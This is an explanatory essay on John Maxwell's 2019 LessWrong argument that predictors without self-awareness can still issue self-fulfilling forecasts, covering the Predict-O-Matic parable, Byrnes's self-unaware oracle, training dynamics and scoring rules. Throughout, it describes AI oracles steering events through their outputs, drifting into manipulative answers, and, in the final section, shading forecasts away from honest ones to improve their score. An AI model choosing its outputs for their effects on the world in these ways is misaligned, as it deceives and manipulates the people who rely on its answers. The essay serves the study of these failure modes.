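# John Maxwell on self-fulfilling prophecies in predictors without self-awareness

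## The dispute over prediction machines that do not know they exist

On 18 November 2019, John Maxwell posted *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence. In the short essay, he argued that a machine that only makes predictions can settle on forecasts that make themselves come true, even if it contains no information that it exists or that anyone acts on its output.

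Some of the forum's members had said they hoped that a predictor unaware of its own existence would not steer events through its forecasts. Maxwell's essay responded a month later that self-fulfilling forecasts could still arise if the predictor computed them in certain ways. Rohin Shah (2020) soon made a stronger claim in *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, writing that keeping a system unaware of itself "doesn't work" as a defence.

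### Oracles, response functions and fixed points

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) defines an oracle as an AI system that takes no action except answering questions. Its answers can still change what happens, because people read them and act on them.

The worry predates AI. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that changes behaviour until the belief comes true. He illustrated it with a fictitious bank run, according to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022) also describes how a rumour that depositors are about to withdraw more than a bank can cope with may fulfil itself and, at worst, cause the bank to collapse.

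Suppose depositors hear a forecast from a machine that everybody trusts, instead of a rumour. Let *p* be the share of depositors the machine predicts will withdraw their money this week, and let the response function *f*(*p*) be the share who would actually withdraw after hearing *p*. Suppose that 5% withdraw if the forecast is 20% or less. Between 20% and 60%, alarm spreads and withdrawals rise in a straight line from 5% to 90%. Above 60%, they stay at 90%. A forecast of 40% then fails, because 47.5% withdraw. Forecasts of 5%, 33⅓% and 90% come true. These are fixed points, forecasts for which *f*(*p*) = *p*. The bank's books are identical in every case, and accuracy alone is no reason to prefer 5% to 90%.

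If *f* is continuous, it has at least one fixed point, because the difference *f*(*p*) − *p* cannot be negative at 0% or positive at 100%, and so must be zero somewhere from 0% to 100%. Without continuity there may be none. For example, if a trusted service announces a traffic jam, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear, but if it announces a clear road, they all take it and it jams, so neither announcement comes true. LessWrong's topic page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* calls a prophecy that makes itself less likely "self refuting". Nuño Sempere's *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* (2020) gives a possible real case. A forecast from the summer of 2014 projected as many as 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 without further intervention, and it may have helped to trigger the response that kept the number far lower.

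Some fixed points are harmless. "The sun will rise tomorrow" is one, because no announcement changes the outcome. Problems arise when *f* has several fixed points, or when its only one is far from what would have happened if the machine had announced nothing.

A paper that Sempere quotes shows that there is always at least one poll forecast that would come true if published and would not change who wins the election. There may also be other forecasts that would come true, but publishing them would make the other candidate win.

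### The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

Maxwell took his example from *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story that Abram Demski, who writes on the theory of AI alignment, posted on LessWrong on 15 October 2019. The Predict-O-Matic is a fictional forecasting machine so widely believed that its answers shape events. Sempere quotes the line "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise." The story proceeds through conversations in which different characters confidently say what such a machine will do.

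An intern generalizes the bank run problem. Several forecasts might each come true if announced, so the machine would have to choose among them somehow.

An engineer replies that the machine only stores probabilities of events, and that its answer to a question is not really separate from the observation it expects. The chance of an observation, given the prediction of it, is therefore the "probability of an event given that event", which must be one. This is mathematically correct, since for any event *A* with a probability above zero, P(*A* | *A*) = P(*A* and *A*) / P(*A*) = 1. Demski later confirmed, in a comment on Maxwell's next post, that he meant "given" in this sense and that the result holds "basically by definition". But this does not address the intern's worry, because the bank is affected by P(*A* | the machine announces *A*), which depends on how depositors respond and can be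 anywhere between zero and one.

A mathematician in the story doubts that learning would lead to a fixed point at all. The machine's forecasts might cycle or wander for ever, as the traffic forecasts would if each one copied the last outcome. Demski compared this with fashion, where common knowledge of a trend kept neckties standard in business for a long time, but other styles lose their appeal once everyone wears them.

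Two days after the story, Demski published notes on which of these views he held. He did not confidently endorse any character's view, and he had meant the ending partly to suggest that nobody had got it right. On choosing among fixed points, however, his view was closer to the mathematician's than to the intern's. Logical induction, an algorithm for assigning probabilities to logical statements, explicitly chooses a fixed point, which requires an exhaustive search that takes a great deal of computation. Ordinary learning algorithms do not choose a fixed point and typically do not guarantee one.

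He thought ordinary algorithms could still have the problem. He wrote to Maxwell that a system which explicitly turns its forecasts into fixed points has "handles" for steering the world by selecting which prophecies come true. A system that does not do this must still output something, and it may drift into self-fulfilling forecasts anyway or give inconsistent answers forever.

### How bad a correct forecast can be

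Earlier in 2019 Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI safety, had explained why it matters which fixed point a machine reaches. When people see an oracle's output, its only correct predictions are self-confirming. Armstrong (2019) pointed out in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that nobody can tell which predictions those are without a very good understanding of the world.

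Armstrong gives the example of a donor who has written you a cheque for £1,000,000 but can give anything from £0 to £2,000,000. The donor asks you to predict the gift, then replaces the cheque with one for a pound less than your prediction. The only accurate prediction is £0. If the donor instead adds a pound, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The original £1,000,000 does not affect either answer. Widening the range, for example by letting the donor also fine you, moves the accurate prediction to the new limit. Self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad because accuracy does not limit how bad the outcome can be.

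Armstrong admitted that the example is contrived. Real donors are not so sensitive to forecasts, and where real prophecies do fulfil themselves, as in politics, the outcome was often already close. He worried more about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. Suppose a smart AI tells the owner of a firm with a yearly profit of a hundred thousand dollars that next year's profit will be zero. The owner gives up and closes the firm, which makes the forecast correct. Had the forecast been ten million, the owner might have cancelled every sound project and staked the firm on its one wild gamble, because nothing else could produce such a profit. These cases do not show that bad fixed points are common, but they do show that a perfect record for accuracy is no evidence that forecasts have no effect on events.

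### Byrnes's self-unaware oracle

One possible solution is a machine that cannot reason about the effects of its answers because it does not know that it exists. Steven Byrnes (2019) proposed this in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, which he called "preliminary brainstorming". He defines a self-unaware system as one that builds a model of the world without specially flagging itself, its parts or its consequences. If such a system runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, its model may come to include, from news stories, an AI project on that supercomputer, but nothing in the model marks the project as "me".

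The user of such an oracle would have it search its model for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer within ten years. The user would then read the scenario and try the treatment, without asking the oracle for advice.

Byrnes thought this about as safe as anyone could hope for. Manipulation, deception and self-preservation all seem to require the information that one is a computation running on physical hardware. And just as, for David Hume, no "ought" follows from an "is", Byrnes held that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person perspective. (He later withdrew one of his examples, and whether ordinary training would produce such a system is a separate dispute.)

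He also saw that the proposal might fail once the cancer cure makes headlines, because the system's model will then include a famous oracle in Mexico. A question about Alzheimer's disease may return a story in which scientists consult that oracle, and if the model portrayed the oracle as manipulative, the answer could be manipulative too. Byrnes dismissed this as a bizarrely specific error that would have to arise without any cause, though he suggested wording the question to exclude AI oracles as a precaution. He also saw no reason to expect a self-consistent model, one in which the system's predictions about itself are correct, but Maxwell later gave a reason in his November essay.

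By August 2019, Byrnes had replaced the proposal with a revised version in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. In a companion post, *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, he described how a predictor could start giving manipulative answers once its model of the world included its exchanges with users.

### Maxwell's dualist predictor

John Maxwell (2019) at first took the reassuring side. On 17 October 2019, two days after the parable, he argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that today's learning algorithms are "Cartesian dualists" about themselves, after the philosopher René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate. Such an algorithm looks for patterns in data about itself as it would in any other data. A dualist Predict-O-Matic might well include a Predict-O-Matic in its model of the world, but only as one more object. Maxwell suspected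 that an algorithm would need special code to treat itself differently.

Maxwell then supposed that the machine models the whole world coarsely, "zooms in" on the part that matters most to the question, and models that part in finer detail, repeating the step as often as it helps. Eventually the part that matters most may be the Predict-O-Matic's own next forecast. To model that in detail, the machine must simulate a Predict-O-Matic, which must simulate another, and so on down a "hall of mirrors". A naive program would recurse forever, which is useless but not obviously dangerous. A better one would detect the recursion and fall back on an outside view, a rough model of the Predict-O-Matic based on its track record. Maxwell allowed that if this record were grim, the machine might predict more grim prophecies, but nothing would have selected the prediction for being self-fulfilling.

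His other argument was that a predictive model cannot account for the announcement of its own forecast, because its input data would have to include the forecast before the model had computed it. Maxwell wrote that this would take time travel. One could run the model again with its first answer added to the data, but a designer can leave out this extra step. Maxwell limited the claim to data that stay fixed during the computation, and offered no guarantee for a machine that observes its own forecasting while it forecasts.

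For contrast, Maxwell described a stock analyst who does take the extra step. The analyst believes that Acme Corp is overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. But a column saying so would make investors sell, and the shares would no longer be overvalued. So the analyst looks for a different column, *c*, that remains true after the world *w* responds to it, so that *w*(*c*) = *c*. Maxwell argued that plain prediction doesn't include this deliberate search for a fixed point.

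The time-travel argument is weaker than it looks. Demski replied that a machine whose behaviour is fairly regular could predict its own upcoming forecast well, if imperfectly, much as it predicts anything else. This requires no information from the future. A machine could also make self-fulfilling forecasts without deliberately searching for them, as he had said of learning algorithms generally.

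Maxwell had invited such objections by offering $100 to the first commenter who could explain crisply what might go wrong with a dualist Predict-O-Matic. He ruled out general safety worries that apply to many designs. He paid the prize to a commenter named Bunthut, with $10 of "interest" because his follow-up was late.

Bunthut had found a way for a machine to make self-fulfilling prophecies without the endless regress of simulating itself in detail. Suppose the machine is a metal box on your desk, and its rough model of that box, seen from the outside, is that it always issues whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. You ask the machine how likely your digital records are to survive for a century. That depends on how well you protect them, which depends on the box's answer. The rough model predicts that the box will give the lowest probability that would come true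 once announced, because people who distrust digital storage buy paper and need clips to hold it together. That number is then the correct answer, so the machine gives it, which makes the rough model accurate.

The belief about paperclips is outlandish, and Bunthut did not explain how a machine would come to hold it. In November, Maxwell replaced it with a far more ordinary one, that the box's predictions always seem to come true.

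### Three things "no self-awareness" can mean

Part of the disagreement came from the meaning of "self-aware". In the discussion of the October post, Byrnes used it for a system that has the information that it exists in the world *and* can affect it, and Maxwell suggested treating those two separately. A further division helps, since a predictor can lack self-awareness in three ways that need not occur together.

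A predictor may have no model of itself. In the bank example, its model of the world would include depositors, branches and balance sheets, but no forecasting machine. Maxwell's November essay extends the argument to this case, using a pair of machines that have "no self-knowledge whatsoever" but receive each other's predictions.

A predictor may instead have a model of itself that it does not recognise as itself. Byrnes's oracle and Maxwell's dualist predictor are both examples. The model can include a trusted forecaster in Mexico, down to its hardware and source code, without connecting that forecaster to the computation the predictor is running.

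A predictor may instead lack the information that its output has effects, which concerns the response function *f* and not identity. A system could have a clear label for itself and still treat *f* as flat, as a weather forecaster rightly does, because forecasts don't affect the weather. A dualist predictor could have *f* exactly right. It would lack the information that the forecaster in Mexico is itself, but it would have everything needed to work out which of that forecaster's announcements would come true. Byrnes's case for safety depends on the machine lacking information about its effects, but his definition only removes the label that marks those effects as its own. The effects remain in the model as ordinary facts about some oracle.

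## Three ways to reach a self-fulfilling forecast without self-awareness

Facts about "some oracle" do no harm if the predictor never uses them to adjust its forecast. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell described three ways it might come to use them. Its model of the world may include a forecaster that is always right, it may simulate a predictor that simulates another predictor, or its users may keep asking it the same question.

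All three can work by repeatedly taking a forecast, working out what would happen if someone announced it, and using the result as the next forecast. A forecast *p* becomes *f*(*p*), then *f*(*f*(*p*)), and so on. Maxwell described this in words, but simple arithmetic shows when the repetition reaches a fixed point.

### Revising a forecast over and over

As an invented example, suppose the forecast is the share of households that will buy a new gadget. A tenth would buy it even after a forecast of zero, and hearing that it is popular persuades others, so *f*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.6*p*. Starting from 0, the successive forecasts are 0.10, 0.16, 0.196 and so on towards the fixed point, 0.25. Each step closes 40% of the remaining gap.

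Now suppose a town has a bridge and a tunnel, and the forecast is the share of drivers who will take the bridge. Drivers avoid the crowd, so *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*. Starting from 0.2, the forecasts alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 for ever. A fixed point exists at 0.5, but repetition never gets there from anywhere else. (Moving only halfway to each new value would reach it in a single step.)

Finally, suppose the forecast is the share of a union's members who will join a strike. If the forecast is below 0.4, only 0.05 join, and if it is 0.4 or more, 0.9 join. Both 0.05 and 0.9 are fixed points, and any first guess reaches one of them in one step. A first guess of 0.39 leads to 0.05, and a first guess of 0.40 leads to 0.9.

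The slope of *f* at the fixed point explains the first two cases. If a forecast is a small distance *d* from a fixed point *p*\*, the next forecast is about |*f*′(*p*\*)| × *d* away from it. Nearby forecasts therefore move toward the fixed point if the slope is between −1 and 1, and away from it if the slope is above 1 or below −1. At exactly 1 or −1, the slope alone doesn't determine what happens; in the bridge case, the forecasts stay at the same distance. If |*f*′| stays below some constant less than 1 over the whole range from 0 to 1, as with the gadget, there is only one fixed point and every starting point leads to it.

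In the earlier bank example, the slope between forecasts of 20% and 60% is 2.125, so repetition moves the forecast away from the fixed point at 33⅓%. A first guess of 30% falls to 26%, then 18%, then 5%. A first guess of 40% rises to 47.5%, then 63%, then 90%.

### Belief in a forecaster that is always right

Maxwell's first mechanism begins with the outside view that the Predict-O-Matic's "predictions always seem to come true". Suppose the predictor generates a story of the future in which the Predict-O-Matic announces X, and then infers that the announcement would lead to X′. The forecast in the story is now wrong, which contradicts the outside view, so the predictor changes the announcement to X′. But announcing X′ would lead to X″, so the predictor keeps revising until it reaches a forecast that would come true if announced.

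This can happen without the predictor recognising the machine as itself. Any forecaster with the same reputation is enough, even one the predictor expects somebody to build in the future. Maxwell called such a forecaster a superpredictor.

Besides believing in a superpredictor, the predictor must work out of chronological order, deciding first what will happen and then what the superpredictor will have forecast. It must also revise one part of its story when another part no longer fits. A predictor that worked strictly forward and never revised would settle the announcement before it got to the consequences, so this particular loop would not start.

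A commenter asked Maxwell to explain the argument more slowly, suggested imagining two identical machines, A and B, each with full information about the other and none about itself, and asked what question would cause trouble. Maxwell's answer is clearer than the essay. Suppose A has records showing that B is extremely accurate. A makes its predictions by something like writing a story about the future, scoring it for plausibility, and keeping the changes that raise the score (hill climbing). Suppose also that an important person will almost certainly consult B soon and base an important decision on the answer.

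A story gets a low score if nobody consults B or if B is wrong. A therefore changes B's forecast to match later events. But the forecast influences the decision, so those events may no longer be plausible, and A changes them too. That makes B's forecast wrong again, so A repeats the process until it reaches a fixed point, where the forecast plausibly leads to the events it predicts.

While writing this out, Maxwell realised he did not think it "would happen for sure". Changing the forecast to match events and changing events to match the forecast each make the story more plausible in a different respect. If each change undoes the other, neither improves the story as a whole.

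This can happen at the bank. Suppose that in a story B forecasts 40% and 47.5% of depositors withdraw. The depositors are behaving realistically, but B is wrong by 7.5 points. If A changes B's forecast to 47.5%, B is right, but 63% of depositors would really withdraw after hearing that number, so their behaviour in the story is now off by about 16 points. If the score counts both kinds of error equally, the change makes the story worse and A rejects it. With the gadget, the same kind of change shrinks the error from 10 points to 6, so A keeps it. Maxwell's doubt therefore applies where the slope is steep.

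He still thought a good search would tend to end at a fixed point, because a story containing one is among the most plausible. He suggested simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a change for the worse, so it can move between mediocre stories until it finds a good one. Alternatively, A could accept any change that improves the part of the story being changed, even if it makes other parts worse. A search can also find fixed points that simple repetition misses. If A could change B's forecast and the withdrawals together in small steps, it could move from 40% down to 33⅓%, and for the bridge it could find 50%.

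Beam search, which Maxwell thought of while writing the reply, needs no revision. A program using it extends many partial stories at once (Maxwell imagined a million) and regularly discards the least probable. When the important person asks B the question, each partial story contains a different answer. As the stories continue, most of the answers turn out false, which is improbable given B's record, so the program discards those stories. The remaining stories are those in which B made a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the bank example, they would include forecasts of 5%, about 33% and 90%, whatever the slope. If there were no fixed point, the program would keep the least improbable stories, perhaps ones in which B is wrong for once.

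This argument does not yet show that A's forecast would fulfil itself. A has found a story in which *B's* forecast comes true, but B may actually issue a different forecast. A's own forecast fulfils itself only if people respond to it as they would to the same forecast from B. That is plausible if A and B are identical machines with equally good records, and it is automatically true in Maxwell's original case, where the superpredictor in the story is the predictor itself. It would not be true if B were famous and nobody read A's output.

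Byrnes had earlier described a similar mistake. Suppose a system assigns a high probability to output X and a low probability to event Y, then learns that X would cause Y. It should raise its probability for Y. If it lowers its probability for X instead, it has started to choose its outputs by their consequences. In Maxwell's loop, too, information about a forecast's consequences changes the forecast.

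### Two beliefs about the box on the desk

Bunthut's metal box, from the prize-winning comment on Maxwell's October post, is a more direct route. The predictor lists the forecasts that would come true and uses its belief about paperclips to pick one, so it doesn't need to revise a forecast step by step.

The two beliefs have different effects when there are several fixed points. Maxwell's belief that the box is always right fits all of them equally well, so in the strike example the first draft of the story would decide between 5% and 90%. A predictor that believes the box favours some result would always choose the fixed point that best fits that result. If it believed the box always issues the most alarming forecast that will come true, it would answer 90% for the bank, however calm its first draft. The forecast would then come true and count as evidence for the belief.

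In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes considered only the second sort of belief when he dismissed the danger that his system would come to see the oracle in Mexico as manipulative. His dismissal seems fair for a belief as odd as the one about paperclips.

But a predictor could come to believe that the oracle in Mexico is usually right without making any strange error, because newspapers would widely report its cure for cancer. Byrnes had lacked a reason to expect a self-consistent model, and the superpredictor belief also supplies one, because it makes the system treat any story in which the oracle is wrong as needing correction. In a footnote, Byrnes did foresee something like this for a self-unaware *agent*, which would start modelling itself and adjusting its behaviour to the model, with results that were hard to predict. Maxwell's first mechanism produces a similar adjustment in a machine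 that only answers questions.

### Simulations inside simulations

The second mechanism again involves the hall of mirrors, the regress in which each Predict-O-Matic simulates the next. In November, Maxwell asked what would happen when the computing power ran out.

Maxwell assumed a program that crashes when it runs out of computing power. If its estimate of its own power is accurate, the real machine probably crashes first, which is safe, because simulating a machine as large as itself leaves no power for its own work. But something in its data might lead it to underestimate its power. It then simulates a smaller machine, which may make the same mistake and simulate a smaller one still. If each machine estimated its power at half the true amount, for example, the tenth simulation down would have about a thousandth of the original machine's power. Eventually a simulated machine is too small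 to finish, and it crashes while all the machines above it keep running.

The machine just above the one that crashes predicts what the world will be like after a Predict-O-Matic has crashed. The machine above that predicts what will happen if a Predict-O-Matic announces that prediction, and so on to the top. Each layer applies *f* once more to the result from below, and no layer checks whether the result is a fixed point.

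The forecast therefore depends on the number of layers. With the gadget, if people treat a crash like a forecast of zero, three working layers give 19.6%. Announcing that would lead to sales of 21.8%, so the forecast is close but not self-fulfilling. Ten layers give 24.8%, which is nearly right. For the bridge, more layers don't help, because the forecast alternates between 80% and 20% with each added layer, and announcing either one brings about the other. In the strike example, the outcome depends on what members would do if the machine crashed and they heard no forecast. If 39% would strike, the layers above settle on 5%, and if 41% would, they settle on 90%.

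This is the most fragile of the three mechanisms. It needs a detailed simulation and the same misjudgement about computing power at every level, and a program that treats the crash at the bottom as an event in the simulated world rather than a fault that stops everything. The smaller machines may also be worse at predicting how people respond, so each layer would apply a slightly different *f*. Maxwell included it because the failure does not depend on self-awareness and only requires that the predictor's model of the world includes something that simulates itself.

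In his October post, Maxwell had asked whether the predictor might find a shortcut. The computation needed to predict the simulated machine's forecast closely resembles the one the predictor is already doing. If the predictor detected this, it might not need to go down through the layers. It could treat the two results as one unknown, *x*, and try to solve *x* = *f*(*x*), thereby searching for fixed points directly. Maxwell did not say whether he expected this to happen.

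### Asking the same question again

In the third mechanism, the Predict-O-Matic gets new data after each forecast, including the forecast itself, and can predict how people will respond to it. When someone asks the question again, it accounts for that response and gives a different answer. This requires no unusual beliefs or simulations. Maxwell imagined operators who ask repeatedly, get a new answer each time, and try to find out what is wrong, until the machine reaches a fixed point and begins to give one answer consistently. The operators may mistakenly think they have repaired it.

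The data still stays fixed during each run, as in Maxwell's October argument. The second run happens because users come back with the same question. The machine's parameters need not change between runs, so this is separate from learning from the results of released forecasts.

The process takes place in the real world, which slows it down and can change *f*. Depositors who have withdrawn their money cannot withdraw it again the next day, and operators who have seen five different answers may not believe the sixth. For the gadget, repeated questions would move the answers steadily towards 25%. For the bridge, the answers would alternate between two values, so the operators would at least see that something was wrong.

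A predictor can reach a self-fulfilling forecast without even a dualist model of itself, as Maxwell shows with two machines that lack self-knowledge and receive each other's forecasts. Suppose the public responds to the latest forecast about the gadget, whichever machine issued it. Machine B announces 0, so machine A forecasts sales of 10%. B then forecasts 16%, and A forecasts 19.6%. Each machine correctly predicts the response to the other's last announcement but leaves out the effect of its own, so every forecast is slightly too low. The error shrinks as the forecasts approach 25%, where it disappears. Both machines would then be consistently right, and each would have good evidence that the other is a superpredictor.

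Demski had described a similar drift in the comments on Maxwell's October post, with one machine and one person. The person often asks the machine what they are going to do, and often does what it predicts if they can see how. At first the machine predicts them in the ordinary way. Following the predictions makes their behaviour a little more regular, and the machine learns these regularities. It learns best the predictions that happen to work well as suggestions, which makes the person's behaviour more regular still. Demski argued that the machine and the person together carry out an optimization, even though neither is looking for a fixed point, and that the line between searching for a fixed point and drifting into one is "blurry".

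Drift is harder to distinguish from a deliberate search if the machine can foresee it. Demski wrote that a predictor which anticipates the process, even partly, will "jump ahead", so that more of the convergence happens inside its computation rather than in the world. A machine that expected two more rounds of questions about the gadget might answer 19.6% straight away instead of 10%. He did not think this was the same as a deliberate search, because such a haphazard process gives much weaker guarantees of finding a fixed point.

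Demski also thought there was a limit to this, because the machine couldn't learn much about its own forecasts if they changed too quickly, as they would if it began to anticipate its own anticipations.

Maxwell took up the idea in the November essay and saw one advantage in it. If the machine's forecast is detailed enough, it will include the whole sequence of questions and answers that leads to the fixed point. People could then read how the outcome comes about and avoid it if they don't want it. This works only if the machine gives users that history along with the final number. A bank that received only the answer "90%" would not learn that its own repeated questions were part of the cause.

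Rohin Shah posted a planned summary of the essay beneath it, and the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, linked to the essay on 27 November 2019. Shah described three scenarios in which self-fulfilling prophecies "would still occur" in an oracle that does not model itself. His example was an oracle that models an AI system whose predictions frequently come true, tries to predict what that system would say, and gives the same answer. This captures Maxwell's main point, that a good reputation can take the place of self-awareness. But it leaves out how the story gets revised, which Maxwell considered half of the problem, and an oracle that only copies another system's expected answer is closer to Bunthut's metal box. Maxwell was also less certain than "would" suggests. His essay mostly uses "could" and "might", and in his reply about machines A and B he allowed that the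 search might never reach a fixed point.

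## How training and scoring change the argument

Maxwell's three mechanisms concern a trained predictor that already has a model of the world and reasons from it. Training can lead to self-fulfilling forecasts even in a much simpler predictor. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, showed this in a comment on Maxwell's October post, using a machine that learns only one number.

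### A learner that assumes its forecasts have no effect

On each round, Kosoy's machine announces A or B, and then one of the two happens. If it announces A, A happens 99% of the time. If it announces B, B always happens. The machine's model leaves out this influence and assumes that A has the same chance on every round. The machine estimates that chance from past outcomes by Bayesian inference, then chooses its announcement at random, giving A the estimated probability. Kosoy thought random drawing was the sensible choice for a machine that has to forecast something as large as a whole speech, because the single most likely speech would be unusual and nobody could list the probability of every possible one.

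If the machine announces A with frequency *q*, A occurs with frequency 0.99*q*. The machine lowers its estimate to match, so it announces A less often, and A then occurs even less often. The frequency is stable only at *q* = 0. Unless the machine's initial beliefs rule out some range of values, it ends up always announcing B, and B always happens. Its forecasts are then always right, and nothing in its data contradicts the assumption that they have no effect.

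Kosoy's result describes the long run, which can take a very long time to reach. If the machine started afresh each time on a large batch of new outcomes, *q* would halve after about 69 batches. But a machine that weighs all past outcomes equally, as Kosoy's does, changes its estimate more and more slowly. After *n* rounds, its expected *q* has shrunk roughly in proportion to *n*^(−0.01), so for it to halve, the number of rounds must grow by a factor of about 2^100. If announcing A made A happen only half the time, a factor of four would be enough. The drift therefore matters in practice mainly where some forecasts fulfil themselves much more reliably than others.

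Byrnes gave an example of such a case in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021). A system learns to predict share prices while people secretly watch its expectations. When it expects a rise, they buy, and the price goes up. When it expects a fall, they do nothing, because they dislike betting against shares. Its expectations of a rise therefore usually come true, while its expectations of a fall often don't, so it gradually stops expecting falls. One of Byrnes's remedies was to tell the system that people are acting on its expectations, so that it can learn the real cause of the rises. In this example, the system comes to make self-fulfilling forecasts because it lacks information about its own influence.

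### Offline and online learning

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on the October post, disputed Maxwell's claim that predictors would be dualist by default. Engineers usually train such systems by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, each meant to reduce its error on some examples. Finnveden saw no reason for this method to favour dualist models. He argued that if training produced a model that reasoned correctly about its own behaviour and found fixed points, its forecasts would come true, and training would keep it.

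Maxwell replied that gradient descent reduces error on the examples it has, without accounting for examples that might arrive later. Those examples might include the machine's own past forecasts, and the machine might learn that an event becomes less likely when a Predict-O-Matic forecasts it. But he repeated his time-travel argument that the machine could not apply this to the current question, because it would not yet have its own answer.

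Finnveden then said they disagreed because Maxwell was imagining offline learning, while he was imagining online learning. In offline learning, the outcomes are fixed in advance, so forecasts cannot change them, and Finnveden agreed that the predictor would end up "pretty dualistic". In online learning, the predictor makes forecasts about the real world and trains on what happens next, and he expected this to select non-dualist models. Maxwell replied that this sounded more like reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take, and that he had not meant that design.

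Finnveden worried that engineers could adopt that design without realising it. They might train the machine on the error between its forecasts and the actual outcomes, and regard this as ordinary supervised learning. But a question could now have several correct answers, and the machine's output would help to decide which one became true. Maxwell accepted that gradient descent can be used in this way, writing "Fair enough, I was thinking about supervised learning."

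In his 2021 post, Byrnes called training on outcomes that already exist "postdiction". The language model GPT-3 learned by guessing the next word in texts often written years earlier, so its guesses could not change the answers. This kind of training does not reward a model for influencing the world.

Offline training may still produce a system that influences the world. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes had argued that if a system trained on fixed data found by chance a strategy for making future data easier to predict, further training would be as likely to discard the strategy as to keep it. He soon became less confident. In the comments on *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, he argued that such behaviour could be a side effect of habits that training rewards. A system that looks for patterns in everything it can access will also find patterns in its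 own situation. Maxwell's mechanisms are also side effects of this kind. A predictor could learn offline that a certain forecaster is always right, and that belief would start to matter once people began consulting the predictor.

### Would a capable predictor stay dualist?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, thought that a dualist predictor would not stay dualist. Machine learning tends to favour simple models. If the training data contain enough about the predictor that it has to model itself, a dualist network would hold two copies of much the same information, one in the machinery that makes predictions and one in its model of that machinery. A network that used the same machinery for both would be simpler. Hubinger argued that training would therefore produce the "ego" that Maxwell thought would need special code.

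Maxwell answered that a learning algorithm doesn't automatically get information about itself. A file-compression program is no better at compressing its own source code than other files, and training a network by gradient descent doesn't make it better at understanding gradient descent. Hubinger replied that the simplicity of the trained model matters, not the simplicity of the data. In a system such as GPT-2, training shapes almost everything about how the model predicts, so both copies count towards its complexity.

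Maxwell then granted that it might be unusually easy for a predictor to model itself, but denied that this would make it aware of itself as an entity. He compared the predictor to someone who expects all staplers to work alike without thinking they are the same object. Hubinger still disagreed when the exchange ended.

Maxwell's distinction seems right, since a network can reuse a computation without labelling the result "me". But this doesn't make the predictor any safer, because reusing the computation would make it easier for the network to find the shortcut from his October post and solve directly for a fixed point. Self-unawareness disappears as predictors improve if Hubinger is right, but it may last if Maxwell is, and the mechanisms he described in November still apply in that case.

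It was also unclear whether anyone could build a self-unaware system on purpose. A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* accepted that such an oracle would probably avoid the dangers of a system that pursues goals, but objected that "we have no idea how to do this". The commenter thought two of Byrnes's three examples, a descendant of GPT-2 and an algorithm modelled on the human neocortex, could become self-aware, because a system that affects the world often predicts it better if its model includes that fact.

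The remaining example was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable way of predicting the data. The commenter thought it might escape only on a technicality, because the method is uncomputable and so can't appear among its own hypotheses. Byrnes conceded that even this example was not obvious, because the predictive program the method selects might be self-aware.

Byrnes hoped to solve the problem by designing the software to keep information about the system's own operations out of its model of the world. This would be a security problem, which he thought more tractable than removing every trace of the system's effects from its data. But he did not expect self-unawareness to arise by default. By August 2019 he thought self-unawareness was unnecessary for safety and possibly harmful to performance, since a record of how a system came to believe something seems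 useful to it. He later noted that he was "no longer personally excited about this direction", because he had come to think that human-level AI would probably need reinforcement learning.

In 2021 he also wrote that using the term "self-awareness" had been his "first and biggest mistake." He now asked whether any step of a computation happens *because of* its expected effects outside the computation. He imagined giving a predictor a record of its own internal activity and training it to predict that too. The predictor would be self-aware in one sense, but it could treat the record as more data and never try to change it, so having information about itself need not make a predictor manipulative.

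### Scoring a forecast that changes the outcome

Since 2020, machine-learning researchers have studied forecasts that affect their own outcomes, which they call performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which engineers optimise a model, then change the data it has to predict by deploying it. The data can mislead them about how well the model works. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) analyses a worst case in which the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. An app's forecasts could then look accurate among its existing users but fail among new ones.

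*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) showed that rewarding a predictor for accuracy often doesn't lead it to fixed points, contrary to Finnveden's assumption. The paper considered a predictor that knows *f* and chooses the forecast with the best expected score, taking its own influence into account. A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities only if the forecast doesn't influence the outcome.

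The gadget from the previous section shows how a false forecast can score better than the one that comes true. Its response function is *f*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.6*p*, and the only forecast that comes true is 25%. Here *p* is now the predicted chance that a randomly chosen household buys the gadget. The penalty is the squared difference between *p* and the outcome, which is 1 if the household buys and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 25% has an expected penalty of 0.1875. A forecast of 0% lowers the true chance to 10%, which makes the outcome more predictable and reduces the expected penalty to 0.1.

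A short calculation shows why this is common. If the true chance is *q*, the expected penalty is *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*. If *q* stays fixed while *p* varies, the slope of the penalty is 2(*p* − *q*), which is zero only for the honest forecast *p* = *q*. But if *q* = *f*(*p*), the slope is

2(*p* − *f*(*p*)) + *f*′(*p*)(1 − 2*p*).

At a fixed point, the first term is zero, but the second is nonzero unless *p* is exactly ½ or the forecast has no influence there. When the second term is nonzero, the predictor can improve its score by moving away from the fixed point.

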